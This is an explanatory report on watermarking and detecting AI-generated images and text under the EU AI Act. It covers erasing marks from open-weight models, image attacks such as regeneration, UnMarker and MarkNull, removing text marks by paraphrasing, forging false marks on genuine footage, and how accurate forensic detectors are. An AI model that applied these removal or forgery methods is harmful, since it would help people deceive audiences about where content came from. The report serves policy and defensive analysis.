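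Image models can lose part of a mark in the same way. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged two copies of a model that carried different codes, the extractor could still read the bits the codes shared, but the other bits came out random. This matters if a developer gives each customer a different code to trace misuse.

### Deliberate erasure

Someone trying to remove a mark can change the model in the same ways as a user who doesn't know the mark exists. Bakshi and colleagues simulated an attacker by continuing to train marked models on ordinary web text, as an innocent user might. This weakened every mark, though OpenStamp's lasted longest.

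Researchers also tried discarding the layer that holds OpenStamp's mark and training a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's perplexity was about 352, compared with 15 for the original, so it was practically useless. An attacker with far more data and computing power might do better, but this would be an expensive way to get an unmarked model when others are available for free.

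Fernandez and colleagues, who developed Stable Signature, tried to train the mark out of the decoder and found it difficult to do without visible flaws. In 2024, Hu and colleagues reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that a different way of fine-tuning removed the mark while preserving image quality, so the developers' test overstated how hard the mark is to remove.

Without the secret key, attackers can't directly check whether they have removed a text watermark. But Zhao and colleagues know of no mark in the weights that would survive an attacker training another model from scratch on the marked output. Attackers can also leave the model alone and alter the finished text or picture.

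### Old copies stay as they are

A person who saved an unmarked model in 2023 doesn't have to attack a mark, or even know that a marked version exists.

Some designs also require the original weights to have stayed private. OpenStamp's detector compares the published last layer with the secret original. Anyone who had both could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark exactly. Bakshi and colleagues therefore state that their method is "not applicable to models whose original weights are already public". Xue and colleagues likewise assume that the developer keeps the unmarked original secret. Neither method can therefore be made secure for old open models, even for users willing to switch.

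Withdrawing the old version does little to stop people from using it. Runway, an AI video company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022 and took it down in August 2024. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their users changed the address. But other people had copies, and the licence let them redistribute the model. An account unconnected to Runway soon hosted the same files on Hugging Face.

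Runway deleted the model from its page for reasons unrelated to watermarks. If it had instead replaced the model with a watermarked version, the mirror could have offered the unmarked one just as easily.

Models already fine-tuned from the old version would not change either. Someone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2023 made a separate model, and a mark added to the original later doesn't carry over to it. To get the mark, they would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, and they may no longer have the training data or the interest.

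Open-weight models have many descendants. Early in 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues cited almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence of how often people share edited versions. In 2026, Scharff and colleagues put the number of merged models there at more than 40,000. These figures cover only models shared on one site, and nobody can count the copies on private computers.

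Some of these models are made to imitate real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, published in 2025, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that could produce deepfakes of identifiable individuals. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

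Many of these variants are LoRA add-ons, which need a base model to work. If a user loaded one with a marked version of Stable Diffusion, the pictures would probably carry the mark, so a marked release would affect add-ons a little more than complete copies. But the add-ons work just as well with the old, unmarked version, and a person making intimate images of somebody without their consent has a reason to prefer that version.

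### Would people switch to a marked version?

A marked version that is otherwise identical offers most users no benefit. Its output is at best as good as before and may be slightly worse. Users also have to download several gigabytes again and check that their existing add-ons and settings still work.

A business that has to comply with Article 50 has more reason to switch to marked weights, but it can usually keep the old model and use the surrounding software to mark the output. For images, it would have to change that software anyway, because a mark in the weights can't supply signed metadata. Marked weights might still suit a small company that doesn't want to maintain watermarking software, if someone offers it a working detector.

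More people would probably use a marked version because it was the default than because of any benefit of the mark. Many users download whatever version a model page or program offers first. If the developer and the makers of popular programs offered the marked version first, most newcomers would get it without choosing it. People who had already installed the old version might switch when they bought a new computer or updated the program. This could gradually increase the share of marked output, mainly among people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

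Developers can also ask users to update. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", which could in principle have supported a move to a marked version. But the developer would have no way of knowing which version somebody ran at home, and it is hard to say which version is the latest when different organisations publish models in the same family.

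Better performance gives users a stronger reason to switch models than marking does. People who want help with programming or research have good reason to replace an open text model from 2023, because newer ones can do far more. Such switching could reduce the share of unmarked text without anyone withdrawing the old models, but only if the newer models mark their output.

Image models may stay in use longer. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small enough to run on a cheap graphics card and has a huge collection of add-ons that don't work with unrelated models. When Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, it had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and users also found it harder to imitate particular artists. Many complained and stayed with 1.5, evidently because they cared more about what they could make than about having the latest version.

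The Oxford study found deepfake variants built on both Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family from Black Forest Labs, so the newer models had not fully replaced the older ones. A fake photograph doesn't need the best available model. If a 2022 model can make a convincing picture of a politician in a crowd, it will still be able to in 2030, even if most people have switched to newer models.

People also keep using old text models for reasons unrelated to quality. Bakshi and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2026 on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, and Zhao and colleagues chose Llama-2-7B partly because earlier watermarking studies had used it. Companies may keep an old model because they have already tested it and built other software around it.

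Developers have a much better chance with models they haven't released yet, because if they add the mark before release, users have no unmarked original to fall back on or merge with. Adding the mark need not take much computing. Scharff and colleagues trained their merge-resistant watermark into a model with eight billion parameters in about six hours on eight graphics processors.

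## How easily can marks be removed or forged?

Researchers can now remove the invisible watermarks from most of the AI-generated pictures they test, often in seconds and with little visible damage. Removing a watermark from text requires more extensive changes, which often make the writing worse. People can also put a false AI mark on a genuine photograph, which may do more harm. But probably only a small minority of people attack marks on purpose, and good image watermarks survive most of what everyone else does to a file.

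### Damage from ordinary handling

People can remove marks by accident when they crop a picture, send it through a messaging app or take a screenshot. These steps can strip metadata, and they also change the pixels, which can damage a watermark. Developers train their detectors on edited pictures to prepare for this, and SynthID-O lost very few marks in Google's own tests.

Some watermarks are easier to remove. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested one that hides a secret code in the random noise from which Stable Diffusion starts a picture. The detector estimates that noise from the finished picture, then reads the code. After the researchers cropped and resized a picture, about half the bits were wrong and the detector could no longer recover the code, although the picture looked much the same.

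In theory, a code made of zeros and ones can survive errors in just under half of its bits. If every bit is as likely to be wrong as right, the code looks random, and a detector that accepted it would have to accept unmarked pictures too. Francati and colleagues prove that the limit for a code with q symbols is 1 − 1/q, so a four-symbol code could survive random changes to just under three quarters of its symbols. How easily an edit reaches that limit depends on the mark's design. For example, a crop should do far less damage to a mark trained on cropped pictures.

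Copying and pasting doesn't harm a text watermark, because the signal is in the words themselves. But translation replaces nearly every word, so it should mostly remove a mark that depends on word choice, even if someone translates the text only to read it in another language.

### Removing a watermark from a picture

Someone trying to remove a mark can apply ordinary edits more heavily, but the picture may look bad before a good watermark fails. More effective attacks target whatever carries the signal.

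One way to remove a watermark is regeneration, in which another model redraws the picture. The model compresses the picture into a short description, usually with some added noise, and rebuilds it. The description keeps what a viewer would notice, such as a dog on a bicycle, but tends to lose the faint detail where many watermarks sit. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) cites a proof that this removes watermarks made of small pixel changes. The rebuilt picture may be blurred or less detailed. Semantic watermarks, which influence the content of the picture, resist regeneration better. The best known is Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern of rings in the noise from which the picture is generated.

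Another way to remove a watermark is to alter the frequencies that carry it. Any picture can be broken down into patterns that vary slowly, like the light across a sky, and patterns that vary quickly, like strands of hair. Kassis and Hengartner (*UnMarker*, 2024) argue that a detector has to check the same features in every picture. Individual pixel values differ too much between pictures to be useful, but the overall strength of each frequency is more stable. They conclude that a robust watermark must be hidden in these strengths, usually those of the slow patterns if it is semantic and those of the fast ones if it isn't.

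UnMarker disturbs those strengths while limiting the visible change. It doesn't need a secret key, access to the detector or knowledge of which watermark a picture carries. Kassis and Hengartner tested it on seven watermarks, and even the most resistant one was detectable in only 43% of pictures afterward. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the method worked more than half the time, including on SynthID and Stable Signature.

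Kassis and Hengartner consider a detection rate of 43% useless. That is true for a single picture, but less true for many pictures posted by the same person. If each picture had an independent 43% chance of detection, someone who posted ten would have a 99.6% chance of having at least one detected.

Some of UnMarker's success came from cropping. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared it with two ordinary image models, FLUX and GPT-4o, on Tree-Ring pictures. Without cropping, both models removed the mark better than UnMarker. When UnMarker also cropped 10% of the picture, the detector found 18% of the marks, compared with 56% after GPT-4o. This may explain why *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls UnMarker ineffective against marks in the starting noise, while UnMarker's developers report defeating one such mark.

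### A competition and a test of SynthID

In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran a competition called "Erasing the Invisible". Teams received 300 watermarked pictures in each of two tracks. In one track they knew which watermarking methods were used but not the exact settings, and in the other they knew neither. The organisers measured the share of pictures in which a detector still found the mark, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and combined several measures of image quality into a second score. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), by a team that came fifth, reports 65 participants.

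*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach that won both tracks. The detector still found the mark in 3.7% of the winners' pictures when they knew the watermarking methods and in 4.3% when they didn't. The runners-up left the mark detectable in 5.0% and 6.3% of theirs, so the result didn't depend on one exceptional team.

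The winners had to balance removing marks against preserving image quality. An early version of their attack on the known methods left only 2.3% of marks detectable but noticeably altered colours and contrast. Repairing the pictures improved the quality score from 0.192 to 0.153, where lower is better, but made a few more marks detectable.

Teams could also check their scores up to five times a day, while a real attacker may have no access to the detector. The two known methods, StegaStamp and a variant of Tree-Ring, came from academic researchers, so we can't infer directly from the results how well a commercial watermark would perform.

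Cao and colleagues tested a commercial watermark in August 2026. They found that watermarked pictures have a strong statistical link between their compressed description and the noise that a public image model would have started from. Their attack, MarkNull, adjusts the description to weaken this link while keeping the scene the same. After the attack, detectors read an average of 53% of the bits correctly across nine published watermarks, barely better than guessing. MarkNull took five to ten seconds per picture, and a faster version took half a second. UnMarker, another attack, needs more than ten minutes per picture.

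They also tried both versions on Google's SynthID and report a 100% success rate, with little loss of picture quality. Google's figures covered ordinary edits, so this result doesn't contradict them.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector for signs of their own attack. A provider could use a similar detector to flag a picture as suspicious after its watermark has been removed, at least until attackers adapt. Other researchers are trying to design stronger marks. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), for example, proposes putting two kinds of watermark in each picture, because UnMarker uses a different attack for each kind.

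### When one watermark damages another

Adding a second watermark to a picture can also suppress the first, and the new mark then points to a false origin. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found suppression with all eight methods it tested, with much less damage to the pictures than regeneration caused. An attacker doesn't need to know which method the original provider used, because a small classifier can usually identify it from the picture.

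A second watermark could also damage the first by accident. An app maker that receives pictures from a supplier may add its own watermark without knowing that the supplier has already done so. The damage might be smaller than in a deliberate attack, where the attacker chooses the second mark for its effect on the first, but the app maker should check that both detectors still work before it starts marking every picture twice. The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues addresses a related problem by requiring that any signal added to help different detectors work together must not weaken the watermarks already there.

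### Rewriting text

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so an attacker can remove it by changing the words. They can do this by hand, by translating the text into another language and back, or by asking a language model that doesn't watermark its output to paraphrase it.

The green-list test gives a rough idea of how much rewriting it takes to remove a mark. A marked passage of 200 tokens with 80 green ones scores about 4.9, above the threshold of 4. If a paraphrase disturbs half the positions, the untouched half still has about 40 green tokens, but the rewritten half has only the 25 expected by chance. The total of 65 scores about 2.4, so the detector misses the passage. In a 1,000-token passage with the same initial share of green tokens, rewriting half would leave about 325 green tokens and a score of about 5.5, so the detector would still find the mark.

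The green list at each position depends on the tokens before it, so replacing one word also affects the test for the words that follow. Changing fewer than half the words may therefore be enough to disturb the test at half the positions.

Francati and colleagues note that paraphrasing often removes only part of the mark and lowers the quality of the text. They see this as an important difference from pictures, where a single edit can remove some marks without visibly lowering the quality.

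### Why a strong watermark may be impossible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that the attacks so far reflect a more basic problem than flaws in current watermarks. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the content's quality, and weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the key and the detector stay secret.

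The first assumption is that the attacker can reliably judge quality, which could be done with another AI model. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that at least sometimes preserve quality, for instance by having a small language model replace a few words.

Suppose a student uses software to change a few words of a watermarked essay at a time. After each change, a judge checks whether the new version is at least as good as the original. If it is, the software keeps the change. If not, it undoes the change and tries another. After enough steps of this random walk, the current version no longer depends on the original essay and is effectively a random choice from all the good essays the software could reach.

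Very few of those essays carry the mark, because a detector with a low false positive rate has to leave most good essays unflagged. Otherwise it would flag too many essays that people wrote themselves. The student therefore almost certainly ends up with an unmarked essay, even without knowing anything about the watermark.

The basic version of the theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false positive rate. If ε is 10%, the attack works at least 45% of the time. The rate is halved because this version assumes only that the walk works when the original has at least median quality. With a broader assumption, the success rate approaches 1 − ε, or 90% in this example.

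The walk must be able to reach the other good answers through small changes without passing through bad ones. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt that this is always possible. Gradually turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*, for example, would probably produce many stories along the way that make little sense.

The theorem also leaves out several situations that matter in practice:

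- It doesn't apply to weak watermarks, which only have to survive specified changes.
- It doesn't limit the number of steps to something an attacker could afford.
- It preserves quality but not meaning. A student may accept any essay that would get the same grade, but someone who wants to spread a particular fake scene needs the picture to keep showing it.
- It concerns removal, so a watermark could be removable and still be hard to forge.

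Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token passages from Llama-2-7B. The green-list watermark's average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, rated the originals only slightly better. The same approach removed two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with a small loss of quality.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often when people checked the quality of the altered text. They generated 270 watermarked texts, applied seven kinds of random change, and counted an attack as successful if the final score resembled that of unmarked text. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average. Ten volunteers then compared samples of the successful texts with the originals and judged about 60% of them worse, which lowered the estimated success rate to about 10%.

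The table shows two of the more effective kinds of change. The percentages are the shares of texts that lost their mark, before and after adjusting for the volunteers' judgments.

| Text watermark | Sentence-by-sentence rewriting | After quality review | Repeated paraphrasing of the whole text | After quality review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 57% | 20% | 44% | 18% |
| SIR, based on the meaning of earlier words | 75% | 49% | 46% | 14% |
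| Adaptive, marks only where many words would fit | 19% | 8% | 45% | 18% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether the changed texts had lost all connection with their starting points, as the theorem requires. Given a changed text and two candidate originals, AI models picked the right one in all 4,555 tests, even after hundreds of changes. This is good evidence that the walk was far from complete, but it doesn't show that the watermark survived, because a text can lose its mark and still be recognisable as a version of the same essay.

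The quality judge was the other weak point. The best automated judge scored 77% on a measure where 100% means perfect agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues expect better AI models to help attackers more than defenders, because the models will judge and edit more reliably. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make these attacks practical. They used small models with modest abilities even for 2025 to do most of their rewriting, so an attacker today could probably do better.

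Zhang and colleagues still think weak watermarks are useful. A weak mark can help developers keep AI text out of their training data, and it makes cheating or spreading misinformation less convenient. A student pasting in an answer five minutes before a deadline won't run hundreds of rounds of editing to remove the mark. A mark is worth having even if it doesn't stop every attacker, provided that nobody treats the failure to detect one as proof that a human wrote the text.

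### Putting a false mark on genuine content

Forgery puts an AI mark on genuine content. *Forging Tree-Ring* argues that this is more damaging than removal for anyone trying to establish where content came from. If a mark has been removed, the detector finds nothing, as it would in most genuine photographs, whereas a forged mark makes it wrongly identify genuine content as AI-generated. A politician caught on video taking a bribe could circulate a copy with a forged watermark and invite journalists to check it with the official detector, so that the video appears to be fake.

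A mark that survives editing can still be easy to forge, so a provider can't judge the risk of forgery from figures on how well a mark survives. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that Gaussian Shading, which marks the starting noise, was hard to remove but easy to forge. The reverse was true of Stable Signature. The paper's proposed design verified ownership in 99% of cases after removal attacks and 96.3% after forgery attacks, though its own developers ran the tests.

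*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image models that generate a picture piece by piece. The BitMark watermark was exceptionally hard to remove, but attackers could forge it without access to the model when the detector used a low threshold. An artist might want to add a forged watermark to a real painting to keep it out of training data, since AI developers may use watermarks to exclude generated pictures.

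Forgers usually lack the provider's model and use a similar public one instead. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) found that the mismatch between the two leaves characteristic distortions that a detector can use to identify forged marks. This defence should weaken as the forger's model gets closer to the provider's. It might offer little protection if a company puts a semantic watermark on the output of an old open-weight model, because the forger can download the same model.

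Anyone can use an open watermarking tool to write a message into a picture as well as to read one, so a message that matches a provider's doesn't prove that the provider put it there. A forger may not need a watermarking tool at all. Making a trivial AI edit to a real photograph can already produce misleading Content Credentials, and it will also add a watermark if the editing software marks everything it exports.

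A provider that keeps fingerprints or logs of its output can check whether it produced a given picture, and those records are harder to fake than a watermark. But a small company adding marks to an old generator may not want the cost or privacy problems of keeping them.

### Public detectors and secret keys

Marks only help the public if people can check them, but access to a detector also helps attackers. Someone with unlimited access can alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the mark disappears. A forger can do the same until a mark appears. Kassis and Hengartner note that earlier attacks worked this way, and they designed their own attack, UnMarker, for cases where a provider restricts its detector.

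Harel-Canada and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the detector's score helps an attacker remove a text watermark. Their attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases when they stopped after a fixed number of changes. The figure would have been 36% if the attacker could have seen the score throughout and kept the version with the best score, though that 36% doesn't account for text quality.

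A downloadable watermark detector may reveal the secret it uses to read the mark. *SpreadMark* (2026) describes a watermark that spreads each bit of its message across the whole picture using a fixed set of secret patterns. The detector needs those patterns to read the message, so anyone who can examine its internal workings can learn them. *SpreadMark* assumes that the patterns stay secret and never change. Replacing them after a leak would help protect new pictures, but the provider would still need the old patterns to check pictures marked earlier.

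Bontcheva and colleagues mostly favour openness. Where the general public may see a system's output, signatories must let the public use the detector, generally for free. They can do this by publishing a specification, offering downloadable software or running an online service. They must give regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other groups free access with no limit on requests.

But the Code also requires good security practice wherever uncontrolled access could endanger the marks, and it encourages limits on how fast people can send requests. An online detection service is therefore the safest choice for most image watermarks. The provider can keep the secret patterns on its own servers, slow down anyone who submits thousands of near-identical pictures, and return a yes or no instead of a precise score that would guide an attacker. The drawback is that users have to upload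 their files to a company, which journalists may not want to do with a confidential source's photograph.

### What the Code requires

Measure 3.3 of the Code treats ordinary handling differently from deliberate attacks. Signatories must make their marks robust to typical processing. For pictures and recordings, this includes compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, pitch changes, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. For text, it includes swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating a passage into another language and back. These are also the main ways to remove a text watermark on purpose, so text providers will find this requirement hard to meet.

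The Code requires signatories to assess how well their marks resist deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification. Signatories choose which threats are plausible for their product. They must also measure whether the detector can recognise a mark that someone has altered to misrepresent where the content came from. Like the Act, the Code sets no minimum score and requires only what is technically feasible.

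A provider whose watermark fails against MarkNull is therefore probably not in breach for that reason alone, as long as no practical alternative does better. It would have more trouble explaining why it had never tested for regeneration, which researchers have studied for years. Under the Code, all of a provider's marks are assessed together, but that helps little here, since anyone able to remove a watermark can also strip the metadata.

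The Code also encourages providers to update their threat assessments often. For a retrofitted product, these updates matter as much as the original choice of watermark. A company that chose its watermark in early 2026 because UnMarker was slow would have had to reconsider by August.

### Why attack a mark at all?

Kassis and Hengartner assume that an attacker can't train a good image model and has to use a company's marked service. That assumption is common in watermark research, but it leaves out the many unmarked models that people can already download. Someone who wants a fake photograph of a politician can make one without a watermark using a 2022 copy of Stable Diffusion.

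Several of the attacks depend on unmarked public models. MarkNull needs an image model of this kind, and regeneration uses one to redraw the picture. An attacker who has that model could often have used it to make the picture in the first place. Similarly, anyone who can run a good open-weight model to paraphrase an essay can ask it to write the essay.

Removing a mark is still worth the trouble when the marked service is clearly better. A newer hosted model may produce more convincing video or follow a complicated request more accurately than anything the attacker can run at home. Some people also decide to hide a picture's origin only after they have made it, when removing the mark is easier than starting again with another model.

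Better watermarks therefore matter most for content that only the newest hosted services can produce. When an old open-weight model can produce the content well enough, stronger watermarks on those services mainly give people who want to deceive others another reason to use the old model.

Someone can avoid a mark by using an unmarked model, but that doesn't help them put a false mark on a genuine recording to make it look AI-generated. Forged marks may even become more useful to forgers as more companies comply with the marking rules, because people will have more reason to believe a detector that finds one.

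## Can AI content be identified when it carries no mark?

Software can often recognise unmarked AI content, but not reliably enough to prove where a single picture or essay came from. Forensic detectors work best on content from generators they were trained on, so old, widely available models should be easier to detect than new ones. A company that runs an old model on its own servers can also check a file against records of the model's past output. Both methods produce errors, and where AI content is rare, even a seemingly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags.

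### The duty to make output detectable

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat Article 50(2) as two linked duties. Providers have to mark their output and make it detectable by giving people who may come across it a detector whose results they can understand. A company that added a watermark to its 2023 image generator but kept the detector private would be in breach.

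The Act requires that people receive this information by the time they are first exposed to the content. The Commission takes that to mean the moment someone opens the detector to check a file, so providers don't have to send a warning with every picture.

Each provider is responsible only for its own output and can meet the duty by checking for its own marks. It does not have to judge whether an unmarked picture came from a copy of Stable Diffusion on someone's home computer.

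Commitment 2 of the Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues requires signatories to have a detector for every kind of mark they use. Each result has to state, where technically feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis. Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, which a newspaper could keep to show which file it checked and when. Signatories must delete uploaded files immediately after the check, which may partly reassure a journalist with a confidential source.

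Public access to text detectors has barely begun. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, describes text detection as an early technology with significant limitations. The company is giving researchers access to text detection first, although anyone can use its tools for images and audio. Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

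### One check across many companies

Someone who suspects a picture is AI-generated usually doesn't know which company's detector to try. For watermarks, Measure 3.4 of the Code lets signatories choose how to solve this problem by the 2 February 2027 deadline.

Signatories can adopt a standard way of querying detectors, so that one checking service can send a file to several companies' detectors and interpret the results. They can add a signpost, a publicly readable signal in the content that identifies the right detector. They can also form a consortium that runs a shared detector and lets any other signatory join, or find another solution that works about as well.

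The standard query method seems best for older products because it also works on files that companies have already marked, while a signpost helps only with files that contain one. However, forwarding a picture to many companies costs more and exposes it to more people, so under the Code, services should read a signpost first where they can.

Companies outside the Code also have to make their detectors work with others. The European Commission lets providers rely on their own watermark detectors only until there is a secure, standardised detector that works for every provider and runs on the user's device.

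Even a perfect shared detector would read only the marks of the companies taking part, so it couldn't rule out an old open-weight model.

Detectors also have to remain available after the product is discontinued. Bontcheva and colleagues require a signatory that closes its detector without a replacement to hand it to the authorities. The public then loses access, though the pictures are still in circulation. An app maker that relied on a specialist firm's detector could have a worse problem if the firm closed, since a new supplier might not know the secrets needed to read the old marks.

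### What forensic detectors look for

Bontcheva and colleagues didn't consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, and they treat it as an optional backup for content whose marks have been removed. Signatories who offer it may show the results only to verified experts.

A camera's lens and sensor leave faint traces in a photograph, and an image model leaves different ones. For example, many models build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can create regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. Developers of detection tools usually train a network on real and generated pictures until it can tell them apart. Some start with a network that already recognises all kinds of images and train only a small final layer. Others use an image model to rebuild the picture and measure what changes.

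Audio detectors examine the raw sound wave or how its frequencies change over time. Video detectors either score each frame and average the results, or look for inconsistent movement between frames.

These detectors learn whatever best separates real from AI-generated pictures in their training examples. If a new generator leaves none of the traces found in those examples, the detector may score its pictures as real. Differences in picture quality can also cause errors. In *Fit for Purpose?*, a test of detectors on political deepfakes, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that one common training collection contains sharp, high-resolution portraits, while most pictures they found on social media were small and heavily compressed. A detector could mistake the effects of compression for signs of AI, or miss real signs weakened by compression.

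### Tests on material from the internet

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of content that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. A team of seven searched for original sources and signs of AI, and excluded anything they couldn't classify.

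Nine open-source detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the test data from their original publications, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on a new collection. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Training the detectors on part of the collection helped, especially with audio. But even then, background music, which a fraudster can add to a cloned voice in seconds, lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made them miss many more fakes.

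Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated since 2018 and that fact-checkers or news media had examined. Most showed American politics. Fakes made up 86% of the images and 82% of the videos, so labelling every item "fake" would have achieved those accuracy rates. Only four of the nine commercial image tools did better than that, and none of the three video tools did. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, but four of the image tools scored below 65%.

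In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors cope with recent generators. They took 271 real clips of people speaking in public and generated 2,420 similar ones with seven models released between July 2025 and March 2026. The nine detectors they tested were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. One scored 0.94 on an earlier benchmark but 0.50 on the new clips. On the commercial generators it scored 0.35, meaning it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

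| Test | Best academic or open-source detector (AUC) | Best commercial tool (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, video | 0.63 | 78% |
| Chandra and colleagues, audio | 0.58 | 89% |
| Chandra and colleagues, images | 0.56 | 82% |
| Lin and colleagues, video | 0.74 | 77% |
| Lin and colleagues, images | 0.75 | 94% |
| Shykula and colleagues, video | 0.70 | Not tested |

The open-source figures are for detectors as released, without further training on the new material. The commercial audio figure may overstate performance because, when Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

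A good AUC also doesn't guarantee accurate results, because it doesn't reflect the threshold at which a tool labels a file fake. Hive's video detector had the highest AUC of the three commercial video tools that Lin and colleagues tested, 0.78, but at the standard threshold it classified only 45% of videos correctly. Ordinary users can't easily find a better threshold, because they would need a set of similar files whose origin they already knew.

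People don't do much better. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, about 118 student volunteers watched silent five-second clips and recognised 53% of the fakes and 76% of the real videos. They caught only 25% of the clips that the open model LTX 2.3 had animated from a real opening frame. Three detectors had an AUC of about 0.8 on the same clips, so software can pick up traces that people don't see.

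### Why older models may be easier to detect

Some of these poor results come from old training data rather than a basic limit on detection. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) more carefully tuned the training of a simple image detector that had done badly on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, close to that of the best commercial tool.

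Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on videos from one open model, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1, which was not in its training data, rose from 0.77 to 0.96, and its average across all generators rose from 0.76 to 0.82. But when they retrained it on videos from LTX 2.3 instead, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.72. Developers can't yet predict well which training videos will help.

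Newer image detectors are better at recognizing images from unfamiliar generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.96 for its detector across 33 generators, and 0.93 on the 14 newest, including GPT-Image-2 and FLUX.2 Klein. The best competing detector scored 0.89 on those 14. However, *AIGI-26* (2026) points out that any benchmark reflects the generator versions available when researchers built it.

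An old open-weight model is convenient to build a detector for, because the original files no longer change and anyone can download them and generate as many training examples as they need. Detection is harder across the model's thousands of variants, since fine-tuning or an add-on may alter the traces left in the output. Later editing and compression may also alter them.

### Errors against human writers

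Many text detectors measure how predictable the words are. Language models tend to pick likely words, so very predictable text may come from AI. But an odd request can make AI text look unpredictable. If somebody asks for a story about a capybara who studies astronomy, a detector that is given only the story will rate "capybara" as an unlikely word, even though the request made it likely.

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, published in 2024, Hans and colleagues adjusted for this by using two similar language models:

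B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The method's score is a fraction. The numerator measures how unlikely the actual words are according to one model. The denominator measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the same passage are according to the other, which gives a baseline for how unpredictable the topic is. A low score suggests that AI wrote the passage. Hans and colleagues reported that the method detected more than 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

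A provider could also run a text through its own models and check how closely their predictions match the text. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) argues that this would flag too many people who happen to write like the model. A person is much less likely to reproduce a secret watermark by accident. Running every model on every submitted text would also cost too much for a free public service.

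People who write in a second language are at particular risk of having their work mistaken for AI text, because they may use simpler and therefore more predictable words. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

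Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, responded with tests of its own product, which Liang and colleagues had not included in their study. It reported false positive rates of 1.4% for English learners and 1.3% for native speakers on texts of at least 300 words, and acknowledged higher error rates on shorter texts. Hans and colleagues found that their method did equally well on essays by non-native speakers before and after grammar correction.

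Independent tests suggest that some commercial detectors have improved a lot. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, in medium-length and long passages. The results of Liang and colleagues therefore don't reflect the accuracy of the best current tools, but a school may not be using one of the best.

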